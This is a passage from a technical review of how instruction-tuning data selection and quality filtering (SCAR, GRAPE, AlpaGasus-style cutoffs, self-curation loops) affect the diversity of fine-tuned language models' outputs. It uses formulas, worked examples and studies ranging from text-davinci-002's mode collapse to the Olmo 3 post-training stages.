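Li and colleagues tested SCAR on four pools of demonstrations, and the table compares it with other ways of choosing subsets of the same size. The synthetic pools combine GPT-3.5-Turbo answers from several sources. The programming figures are averages of the one-attempt and ten-attempt success rates across four languages. The other figures are AlpacaEval win rates.

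| Pool and share selected | Full pool | SCAR | Random | AlpaGasus-style scores | Longest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, human, 25% | 39.5 | 39.2 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 38.4 |
| Programming, synthetic, 25% | 42.7 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 39.5 | 42.1 |
| Open-ended, human, 10% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Open-ended, synthetic, 10% | 3.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

SCAR beat random selection in all four pools and roughly matched or exceeded the full data, although the differences on the human open-ended pool were small enough to be noise. The clearest gain was on the synthetic open-ended data. Selecting the longest answers did equally well there, mostly because one source's answers were consistently longer, so selecting by length also selected a single style.

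Li and colleagues also tested SCAR on two models with public training data. OLMo 7B had a win rate of 3.9% after training on 320,000 demonstrations, 4.1% after training on the 2,500 that SCAR ranked highest, and 5.6% with the top 5,000. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter programming model, scored 40.1 with SCAR's top 2,500 demonstrations and 37.9 with all 13,000. They report no results for random subsets with either model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from SCAR's choices.

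With the smaller sets, OLMo's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 38.6 to about 26, barely above the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The test required an exact answer string, so the score may have fallen because the smaller sets taught the model to answer in a different format. With Llama 3 8B and the synthetic pool, the smaller sets raised the MMLU score.

### GRAPE and the answer a model already expects

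SCAR uses the same ranking for every model. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) argues that the best answer depends on the model to be trained. Its method, GRAPE, collects several answers to each instruction from existing datasets or various models. It computes each answer's probability under the base model and keeps the most probable for ordinary SFT.

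The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so Zhang and colleagues normalise it by length. In the usual form of this correction, the rule for instruction $x_i$ with candidate answers $\mathcal{R}_i$ is

$$y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}_i} \; \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x_i, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose there are three candidate replies to the parent of the bored, gifted child. The numbers are invented, and the third column gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

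| Candidate | Tokens | Probability per token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list from one model | 60 | 0.6 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Paragraph from another model | 40 | 0.5 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Chess-club reply from a parent | 20 | 0.3 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

GRAPE keeps the list because it has the highest probability per token. Without the correction for length, GRAPE would keep the chess-club reply only because it is short.

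Zhang and colleagues first tried this on about 80,000 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Six models supplied extra solutions, and the researchers removed those with wrong final answers, so every method chose among valid solutions. The scores below are averages over six programming and mathematics benchmarks. The second column is for training only on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest teacher. The third is for a training set three times as large, with answers chosen at random.

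| Base model | Strongest teacher's answers | Three times as many answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE's advantage was as large as 13.8 points over the strongest teacher and 17.3 over the larger dataset, on benchmarks with checkable answers.

The second experiment used data from two open projects, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. GRAPE kept one answer for each of 350,400 instructions that had at least two. Llama 3.1 8B trained on those answers averaged 35.9 on a broader set of benchmarks, compared with 32.8 when trained on randomly chosen answers and 33.2 when trained on all 1.58 million available demonstrations. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 48.6 with GRAPE's choices, 46.1 with random ones and 42.4 with all the demonstrations.

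### Why uniformity could help a small training set

One explanation is that uniform data contains fewer patterns. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations use eight layouts equally often, and nothing in the instructions indicates which layout an answer will use. The model sees each layout only 125 times, and even a perfect model has an average loss of $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ per answer from not knowing the layout. If all the answers share one layout, the model sees it 1,000 times and that loss disappears, but only because there is less to learn.

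If this explanation is right, consistency should matter less as the dataset grows, and SCAR's programming results fit that. CodeLlama solved 29.8% of problems on the first try when trained on 944 demonstrations with rewritten answers, and 26.6% when the answers were written by people. With 10,000 demonstrations, the figures were almost identical (31.66% and 31.65%), even though the rewritten answers were still far more uniform. Training on direct answers still gave the best result, 35.1%.

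The other explanation is that familiar answers conflict less with what the base model already does. Training has to change the model less to make them likely, which may protect knowledge from pretraining. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that models give lower perplexity to answers written by other models than to answers written by people, and that they usually learn more from the model-written ones. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports the same ordering for summaries of legal opinions. Small models learned most from the teacher whose summaries they assigned the highest probability, and expert-written summaries had by far the highest perplexity. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that in long chains of reasoning, small deviations from the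 teacher's style can add up until the student reaches situations that its training didn't cover.

There is little direct evidence that GRAPE disturbs a model less. Zhang and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the parameters and found that the most probable answers moved them less than the least probable ones, but the difference was under half a percent. Probability is also not a good guide in some settings. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) compared long reasoning from several teachers and found that answers with higher overall probability could produce a less accurate student. Scoring each reasoning step within a short context worked better, by up to 9.4% in mathematics.

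Training a model on its own solutions, which takes familiarity to the limit, does not help either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 this way, compared with 36.8 on the original solutions. They attribute the lower score to less diverse solutions, but they do not measure diversity. The number of answers per problem may matter too. In their main reasoning experiment, GRAPE kept an average of about 3.5 answers per problem. When they kept only the most probable original answer to each problem, Mistral 7B scored 29.8, better than with a random one (27.1) but worse than with all of them (32.7). Using all the answers also meant more training data, so variety is only one possible reason for the higher score.

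### Whether the trained models became less varied

Neither paper appears to report how much a trained model's answers to the same prompt vary. AlpacaEval compares one answer per instruction, and most of the other benchmarks count correct results. Other researchers have measured the loss of variety in trained models, but not with SCAR or GRAPE.

Li and colleagues examined the variety of words in their training data. In a selected subset of 2,500 human-written demonstrations, the ratio of different words to all words in the answers fell from 23.4 to 16.6, whereas random selection left it at 23.2. A second measure, less sensitive to length, did not change. They consider the reduction unimportant because the instructions remained varied, which concerns diversity across prompts.

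The closest thing to a test of within-prompt diversity is the success rate when a model gets ten attempts at each programming problem. If all ten attempts were the same, nine of them would add nothing. On the Python problems, CodeLlama trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewritten answers solved 28.6% with one attempt and 52.6% with ten. Trained on direct answers, it solved 33.0% and 51.5%. The extra attempts helped less, which may be because the programs had become more alike or simply because the first attempt succeeded more often. With Llama 2 70B's answers, however, both rates rose.

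### Uniform tone and uniform content

A developer might reasonably want every answer in the same polite tone without wanting every parent to get the same advice. SCAR's experiment with rewritten answers shows that making the form uniform brings some of the benefit by itself. But the ranker also learns to put direct answers above rewritten ones, and the two are meant to differ mainly in how predictable their content is. In the paper's regression, features of meaning predicted perplexity much better than features of form did. So an acceptable but unusual answer can score lower because of its idea, even when its tone is right. Training the ranker only to prefer rewritten answers to human-written ones would target form more closely, but the paper does not test this.

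GRAPE makes no such distinction, because it scores the whole answer with a single probability. The chess-club reply might be improbable because of its abrupt opening, its first-person anecdote or its recommendation, and we couldn't tell which from the score. This matters more in advice, where the uncommon suggestion may be the useful part, than in mathematics, where an uncommon method reaches the same result.

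Rewriting every answer in one style can remove content, even when the rewrite is supposed to preserve the meaning. LIMA includes a question about why FIFA, football's governing body, opposes instant replay. The human answer gives the reasons, then explains that FIFA had begun to change its mind and had approved goal-line technology in 2012. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrite keeps the reasons but leaves out the change of mind.

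## How a score cutoff changes the distribution a model learns

SCAR and GRAPE explicitly select for uniformity, but an ordinary quality cutoff can also produce it. The size of this effect depends on how often each kind of answer passes the cutoff and how closely the model copies the answers that remain.

### The size of the change

Let $p(x, y)$ be the distribution of demonstrations before filtering, with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and let $Z$ be the share that reaches the cutoff $\tau$. The filter removes everything below the cutoff and leaves the rest in the same proportions to one another, so each surviving demonstration becomes more probable by the same factor:

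$$p_{\text{kept}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} p(x, y)/Z & \text{if } G(x, y) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The KL divergence of the kept data from the original is the average logarithm of this factor. The factor is always $1/Z$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{kept}}\,\|\,p) = \log\frac{1}{Z} = -\log Z.$$

For AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues kept 9,229 of 52,002 demonstrations, so $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{kept}}\,\|\,p) = \ln(52{,}002/9{,}229) \approx 1.73$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Their looser cutoff of 4.0 kept about 39,000, which gives 0.29 nats. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{kept}})$, is infinite because the original data contains answers that never occur in the filtered data.

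The 1.73 nats are an upper limit on the change in any one feature of the data, such as its topics or layout, and the actual change can be far smaller. AlpaGasus's filter cut the share of coding demonstrations from 1.4% to 0.9%, and that shift accounts for less than 0.001 nats. So the share of data a filter keeps doesn't show how much variety it removed.

### Changes in prompts and changes in answers

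A filter can change which prompts the data contains and which answers they receive. Write $a(x)$ for the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ passes. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into these two changes:

$$-\log Z = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{kept}}}\left[\log\frac{a(x)}{Z}\right]}_{\text{change of prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{kept}}}\big[-\log a(x)\big]}_{\text{change of answers given a prompt}}$$

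If every prompt has the same pass rate, the prompts keep their original proportions and only the distribution of answers changes. Only the mix of prompts changes if the filter accepts every answer to some prompts and no answer to the others. Most filters presumably fall in between. Suppose the pass rate is 30% for half the prompts and 5.5% for the other half, so that the filter keeps 17.75% of the data, the same fraction as AlpaGasus. The change in prompts then contributes 0.26 nats and the change in answers 1.47.

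Nobody can calculate this split from the Alpaca data, because each prompt has only one recorded answer. That answer either passes or fails, so the observed $a(x)$ is always 0 or 1. Removing prompts with their answers also changes the range of answers that a model sees after prompts of a given kind, for example by removing most of the plain paragraphs that follow requests for advice. With one answer per prompt, a filter therefore affects within-prompt diversity through features that answers to many similar prompts share.

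### A worked example

Suppose that 70% of the acceptable answers to one kind of request are in the house style and 30% are unusual, and that the judge passes 25% of the house-style answers and 5% of the unusual ones. These numbers are invented, since no study has measured the two pass rates.

| | House style | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 70% | 30% |
| Pass rate | 25% | 5% |
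| Share of all acceptable answers that are of this type and pass | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Share of the kept answers | 92.1% | 7.9% |

The probability that two randomly drawn answers are of the same type (the collision probability over types) rises from $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ to $0.921^2 + 0.079^2 \approx 0.85$.

The filter keeps 19% of the acceptable answers, so the total divergence is 1.66 nats. Only 0.15 of that comes from the new mix of types, and the other 1.51 comes from selection within each type. The ratio of the pass rates determines the new mix:

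$$\frac{\text{unusual}}{\text{house style}}\ \text{after} = \frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.086.$$

A more lenient judge that passed 50% of common answers and 10% of unusual ones would keep twice as much data, but unusual answers would still make up 7.9% of it. Lowering a cutoff therefore helps variety only if it raises the pass rate of unusual answers by a larger factor than that of common ones.

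### Filters that leave variety alone or increase it

If both types pass at 19%, the filter discards just as much data, but the unusual share stays at 30% and the collision probability at 0.58. A judge that checked only the result of a calculation would have this effect if unusual solutions were right as often as ordinary ones.

A filter can also increase variety if it mostly rejects boilerplate. Suppose 60% of the replies in a dataset are the same stock phrase, and four specific replies make up 10% each. If the filter keeps 10% of the stock replies and 50% of the specific ones, the stock phrase falls to 23% of the data and each specific reply rises to 19%. The collision probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

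Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, tested a filter of this kind on an earlier generation of chatbots, which tended to give dull replies. Their data came from DailyDialog, a set of 13,000 everyday conversations. For each reply $t$ they calculated the entropy of the remarks $s$ that it had followed,

$$H(t) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid t)\,\log_2 p(s \mid t).$$

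"I don't know" has high entropy because it follows many different remarks, while a reply that occurs only once has an entropy of zero. The filter removed every pair whose reply had an entropy above 1 bit, about 7% of the training data. No judge rated quality.

Filtering increased the average reply from 8.6 to 10.9 words and the entropy per word from 7.30 to 7.67 bits, meaning that the chatbot used less common words. The ratio of distinct words to all words fell from 0.0290 to 0.0266, but longer replies lower this ratio. Multiplying it by the reply length shows that the number of distinct words grew by about 16%. After much longer training, the filtered model still had slightly higher entropy than the unfiltered one, but by the same calculation it used no more distinct words. On a noisier set of Twitter conversations, the filter made replies longer but lowered the entropy per word.

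The chatbots always produced the most probable reply, so these gains are in diversity across prompts. Csaky and colleagues also tried the reverse filter, removing remarks that had received many different replies, such as "What did you do today?" This lowered the entropy per word to 7.19 bits, below that of the unfiltered model. Removing boilerplate replies thus seems safer than removing remarks that draw varied replies.

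### How fine-tuning can miss its target

The worked example gives the mix of answers in the training data. The fine-tuned model might match that mix, or it might be narrower or more varied. Skobelev and colleagues studied this in September 2026 by comparing the collision probability $C$ of a fine-tuned model $q$ with that of its target $p$, the distribution that supplied the training data. Their collision ratio is

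$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as its target. Above 1, its answers coincide too often, which is mode collapse relative to that target, and below 1 they vary too much. At $R = 2$, the model has half as many effective choices as the data.

Training the same model again on a fresh sample gives slightly different probabilities, so Skobelev and colleagues average over many such runs. Write $\hat q$ for the probabilities from one run and $b = \mathbb{E}[\hat q] - p$ for the average error. Then, for the next token in a fixed context,

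$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat q)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\lVert b\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\,p^{\top} b}_{\text{alignment}}\Big].$$

Variance measures how much the runs differ, and squared bias measures the size of their shared error. Neither can be negative, so they can only increase collapse. Alignment is positive when the shared error adds probability to common answers and negative when it adds probability to rare ones. Three cases show how the terms add up for a target with 70% of one answer and 30% of another, where $C(p) = 0.58$.

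| What the runs learn | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average $C(\hat q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half learn 80/20 and half learn 60/40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| All learn 80/20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| All learn 50/50 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the runs are right on average, but the model is still too repetitive because each run gives too much probability to whichever answer was more frequent in its own sample. Raising a probability increases its square more than lowering it by the same amount decreases it. Only the alignment term can make a model too varied, and only when it is negative enough to outweigh the other two terms.

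$C(q)$ and $C(p)$ differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence. A collision involves a pair of independent answers, and the KL divergence between two distributions of such pairs is twice that for single answers. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their divergence, so the two factors of two cancel. $C(q)$ therefore approaches $C(p)$ as the divergence approaches zero.

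### Experiments with artificial languages

To measure the three terms separately, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages in which they knew the exact probability of every next token. For each language they trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 sample sizes, 10,000 models in all.

In the first language, the models began with random parameters, so they spread their probability widely. Alignment was negative at every sample size. At the smallest size, 32,000 sequences, it outweighed the other terms and left the models more varied than the language. At most larger sizes, variance and squared bias outweighed it, and the models repeated themselves too often.

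For the second language, the researchers first trained each model to favour the 32 most common tokens, roughly as a pretrained model might start with strong biases. After fine-tuning on only 500 sequences, the models' collision ratio averaged about 4.5, and nearly all of the excess came from variance. Alignment was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, where it accounted for at most 31% of the excess. In these experiments, collapse came mainly from random sampling and general error, and much less from a pull towards common tokens.

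### Experiments with surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of two to four billion parameters on people's answers to the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. The human collision probability was the share of pairs of respondents in the same group who chose the same option. The researchers calculated it only for groups with at least 60 answers.

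They also used CodeNet, a collection of solutions that people had submitted to programming problems. Two complete programs are almost never identical, so this experiment measured similarity instead. A parser turned each program into a tree, and the similarity of two programs was

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn one tree into the other}}{\text{total number of nodes in both trees}}.$$

In one problem, a program has to print $A + B$ if $A$ divides $B$ and $B - A$ otherwise. Two people's solutions used the same conditional and differed by 2 edits over 68 nodes, for a similarity of 0.97. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems. The table shows median collision ratios and uses the General Social Survey to represent the three surveys.

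| Model | Survey, before fine-tuning | Survey, highest at any training size | Survey, all data | Programs, before | Programs, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform on every survey, with ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Qwen3.5-2B started close to human variety, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it much worse before more data reversed the decline. With more than roughly 3,000 fine-tuning examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the right ratio.

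The fine-tuned models put little probability on the wrong options. This had to be checked separately because a model can have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers, for instance by swapping the shares of two options. The median share of probability on the wrong options fell from 32–76% before fine-tuning to 6–11% after it. The ratios also held up, at 1.03 to 1.08, against respondents whose answers the researchers hadn't used for training or for checking progress.

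The results for programs are less certain. The measure excludes output that isn't valid Python, and only 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's output was valid before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% after. The models also ran with different default settings. When Skobelev and colleagues restricted the comparison to problems with enough valid programs at both stages, as in the table, all four ratios still moved closer to 1, though the improvement for gemma-2-2b-it was tiny.

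Unlike Alpaca, both datasets contain many answers to the same prompt, because many respondents in a group answered the same question and many programmers solved the same problem. The models could therefore learn the variety of answers to a prompt directly. A model trained on one answer per prompt has to infer that variety from similar prompts, and these experiments don't test how well it does so.

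### Matching a filtered target

The CodeNet experiment already used filtered data, as Skobelev and colleagues kept only submissions that the contest's automatic judge had accepted, about 1.8 million of 3.3 million in Python. The models moved towards the variety of the accepted programs because they had learned from those programs. An automatic judge of correctness shouldn't favour one layout over another, so this filter may have removed little variety, but the researchers didn't compare accepted programs with rejected ones.

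With a filter that prefers a house style, the same accuracy works against variety. If a model copies the kept answers in the worked example perfectly, its collision ratio is 1 when measured against the filtered data. Measured against the acceptable answers that existed before filtering, it is $0.855/0.58 \approx 1.47$. The total error splits accordingly:

$$C(q) - C(p) = \underbrace{C(q) - C(p_{\text{kept}})}_{\text{error in copying}} + \underbrace{C(p_{\text{kept}}) - C(p)}_{\text{effect of the filter}}.$$

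Skobelev and colleagues write the same kind of identity for training on preferences, where the objective may favour a narrower distribution than that of people's answers. Collecting more filtered data can shrink the copying error, but in the example the filter's contribution stays at 0.27.

To be as varied as the original answers, the model would need a collision probability 0.2746 below that of the filtered data. By the KL bound, this requires a divergence of at least $0.2746^2 \approx 0.075$ nats between the filtered mix of types and the model's, so any model that fits the filtered mix more closely is less varied than the original answers. The bound is much less informative about the exact wording of long answers.

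One way to try to recover the lost variety is to raise the sampling temperature $T$, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities by changing $q(y)$ to a value proportional to $q(y)^{1/T}$. In the example, $T \approx 2.9$ would bring the unusual type back to 30% if temperature affected only the choice of type. In practice it also flattens every other choice, including the choice between right and wrong answers. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that temperature can't change how answers rank by probability. If filtering has made a formerly common answer rarer than a formerly uncommon one, no temperature restores their original order, even if it restores the original collision probability.

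### The effect of a smaller training set

Filtering also leaves less data, and this could reduce variety even when every type passes equally often. If a model simply counted how often each answer to a prompt occurred, its expected collision ratio would be

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{N - 1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples for that prompt and $N = 1/C(p)$ is the effective number of different answers. With 100 equally common answers and 1,000 examples, the ratio is 1.10. Keeping AlpaGasus's share of the data leaves about 177 examples and raises it to 1.56. For a choice between two formats the same cut makes almost no difference, because 177 examples are plenty for estimating one percentage. The loss would therefore affect the range of ideas, names or openings more than the choice between a list and a paragraph.

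This is an inference about filtering, since Skobelev and colleagues did not compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. They also warn that the formula doesn't apply to neural networks, which share what they learn across prompts. Their experiments suggest that the effect on variety can differ between models. Small samples made Qwen3.5-2B too uniform and left the models with random starting parameters too varied, while the other three survey models stayed near their original ratios at the smallest sizes. Heavy filtering may therefore leave a model with more of its earlier habits, whatever they are.

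### Repeated filtering of a model's own answers

Some methods repeatedly train a model on its own best answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples. It shows that fine-tuning on the positively rewarded answers amounts to imitating a distribution that weights each answer by its original frequency times its reward. A cutoff is the simplest case, where every kept answer has a reward of 1.

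In the worked example, each round of filtering divides the odds of an unusual answer by five. If the model reproduces the mix of answers that were kept, and its new answers are filtered at the same pass rates, the unusual share falls from 30% to 7.9% after one round, 1.7% after two and 0.3% after three.

The pass rates might change, though. If the model also learned exactly which answers of each type pass, all of its new answers would reach a fixed cutoff, so the second round would remove nothing and the share would stay at 7.9%. The share would keep falling if the model learned the style but still produced failing answers at the old rates, or if the developer kept only the best answers in each round, so that the standard rose as the model improved.

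Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse selection by comparison. In each round the model produces $K$ independent outputs, and a person or program picks one. The chance of picking output $y$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r$ is a reward that measures how much the chooser likes it. The next model trains only on the picks. When $K$ is very large, one round changes the distribution to

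$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}.$$

In this model, the five-to-one ratio of pass rates corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ between house style and unusual answers. After $t$ rounds, each output's original probability is weighted by $e^{t\,r(y)}$, so even a small preference eventually dominates. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the distribution converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, and the probability of all other outputs goes to zero.

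The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the reward has an upper limit and never changes, and that the first model already has some chance of producing outputs with the highest reward. It also assumes that no original data is added, and that each new model can represent any distribution and fits the selected outputs exactly. Real models can't represent every distribution or fit exactly, so the theorem shows which way selection pushes a model but doesn't predict how far a particular assistant will narrow in two or three rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the fixed reward and lets users' preferences change along with the model, but still lists a collapse of diversity among the risks.

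Ferbach and colleagues also ran the process on an image generator trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost nothing else. A second reward, closer to a quality score, was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, which favours clear images without targeting any particular class. The mix of classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge with no explicit preference for a style could narrow a model's answers in the same way if it scores some styles higher.

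Using more than one reward can stop the collapse. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) choose at random between two rewards for each selection, using the first with probability $q$. They prove that if each reward strongly favors a different group of outputs and adds little to the other group's chance of selection, both groups survive, and the group favored by the first reward ends up with a share close to $q$.

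In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the entropy of the classes was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two used equally often, and 1.69 with five. Ten equally common classes would give 2.30. When the minority preference governed 30% of selections ($q = 0.3$), the entropy was only 0.04, although a 30/70 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.61. The minority preference had practically no effect until it governed around 40% of selections. A second judge that prefers unusual answers might therefore need to decide a large share of the selections to make a difference. When Falahati and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on texts selected for two different target lengths, the lengths stayed more varied the further apart the targets were.

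Adding original data in every round also limits the narrowing. In the worked example, if half of each round's training data comes from the unfiltered answers, the unusual share settles at about 17% instead of vanishing. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit for the case where curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the mixture. With $\lambda$ curated examples for each original one, the divergence from the original data never exceeds $-\log(1 - \lambda(K-1))$. For pairs of outputs ($K = 2$) and one curated example per two originals, the limit is 0.69 nats. When they mixed real photographs into the confidence experiment at that rate, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) likewise finds that real images move the output back towards the original distribution, but that a small amount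 is not enough when someone deliberately corrupts the selection.

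## Evidence on diversity in trained models

Researchers have to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them to find out whether filtering makes a model's answers less varied. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, did this in 2022 with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose training turned out to include a strict quality filter. Later studies measure variety more systematically, but the models they compare differ in much more than filtering.

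### text-davinci-002 and samples rated 7 out of 7

Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" and kept getting nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer. The model gave many of the tokens in these replies a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. An older base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Janus called this mode collapse and attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which training favours the answers that a reward model scores highly.

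These results depended partly on the prompt. Another user repeated the question about bugs and found that the model began with "Yes" about 38% of the time and with the noncommittal reply about 36%. When asked for a clear and concise answer, the model gave a direct one over 95% of the time. Its random numbers were also spread much more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, but less so when the same code appeared in a chat. The model could still produce varied numbers, but it rarely did so when acting as an assistant.

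Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model and corrected the account. OpenAI's documentation then described the method as SFT on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Selecting samples this way is much like AlpaGasus's filter, except that people gave the scores and only samples with full marks were kept. A labeller who sees one answer at a time has no reason to mark down 97, which is as good a random number as any other. The model's preference for 97 shows only across many answers.

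A few months later, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran similar prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF and whose outputs were later used to train Alpaca. They compared it and text-davinci-002 with their base model, code-davinci-002. On Janus's two number prompts, text-davinci-002 collapsed but text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97. On the other prompts, no model consistently gave the least varied answers, and on one of them the base model's answers appeared to vary least.

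In these tests, SFT on top-rated samples narrowed the model more than RLHF did, but people who used the models for poetry reported the opposite. They found that the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, kept returning to cheerful rhyming verse even when told not to rhyme, while the SFT model, text-davinci-002, readily changed subject and form. The number prompts measure only how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token, and a model can vary its words and still write the same kind of poem every time.

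The ratings may not have caused the collapse. According to Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, the rated samples came from a mix of earlier trained models, with probably very few from base models. If those models already repeated themselves, text-davinci-002 may have learned the repetition from them. The results for text-davinci-003 are some evidence against this explanation, because they show that RLHF need not produce the same repetition. Settling the question would require a second model trained on unrated samples from the same sources, and OpenAI does not appear to have released one.

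### Following Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Later studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, note that earlier studies attributed the loss to SFT in reasoning tasks and to the reward stage or preference training in creative ones. They examined the question with Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage, so outsiders can see at which stage variety falls.

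Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions with seven billion parameters each: the base model and 12 versions from three lines of further training.

| Line | Training | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Think | SFT on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Instruct | starts from Think's SFT version; SFT on 2.2 million examples from several sources, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 3 |
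| RL-Zero | reinforcement learning only, directly on the base model | 6 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. Think's teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning. Instruct's sources included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Karouzos and colleagues used 15 tasks covering summaries, programming, mathematics, general instructions, stories and contested questions, usually with 500 prompts each. Every model wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the same sampling settings, so the study directly measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing answers.

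### Four measures of variety

Their main measure, semantic diversity, uses embeddings. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_K$, it is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

This is 1 minus the collision probability in its similarity form. It is zero when all the answers have the same embedding.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by $K$. If 16 answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between them, the Vendi score is 2 and $D$ is 0.53. With 15 identical answers and one unrelated one, the score is about 1.3 and $D$ is 0.125. Because both measures use the same embeddings, their agreement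 is not independent confirmation.

The third measure counts distinct words and short phrases, corrected for length, so it captures variety of wording. The fourth uses a classifier trained to recognise whether one statement implies or contradicts another. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means they contradict one another more than they agree. The classifier compares the sentences of two answers in order, first with first and second with second, so it works poorly if the answers make the same points in a different order.

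### What each stage removed

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

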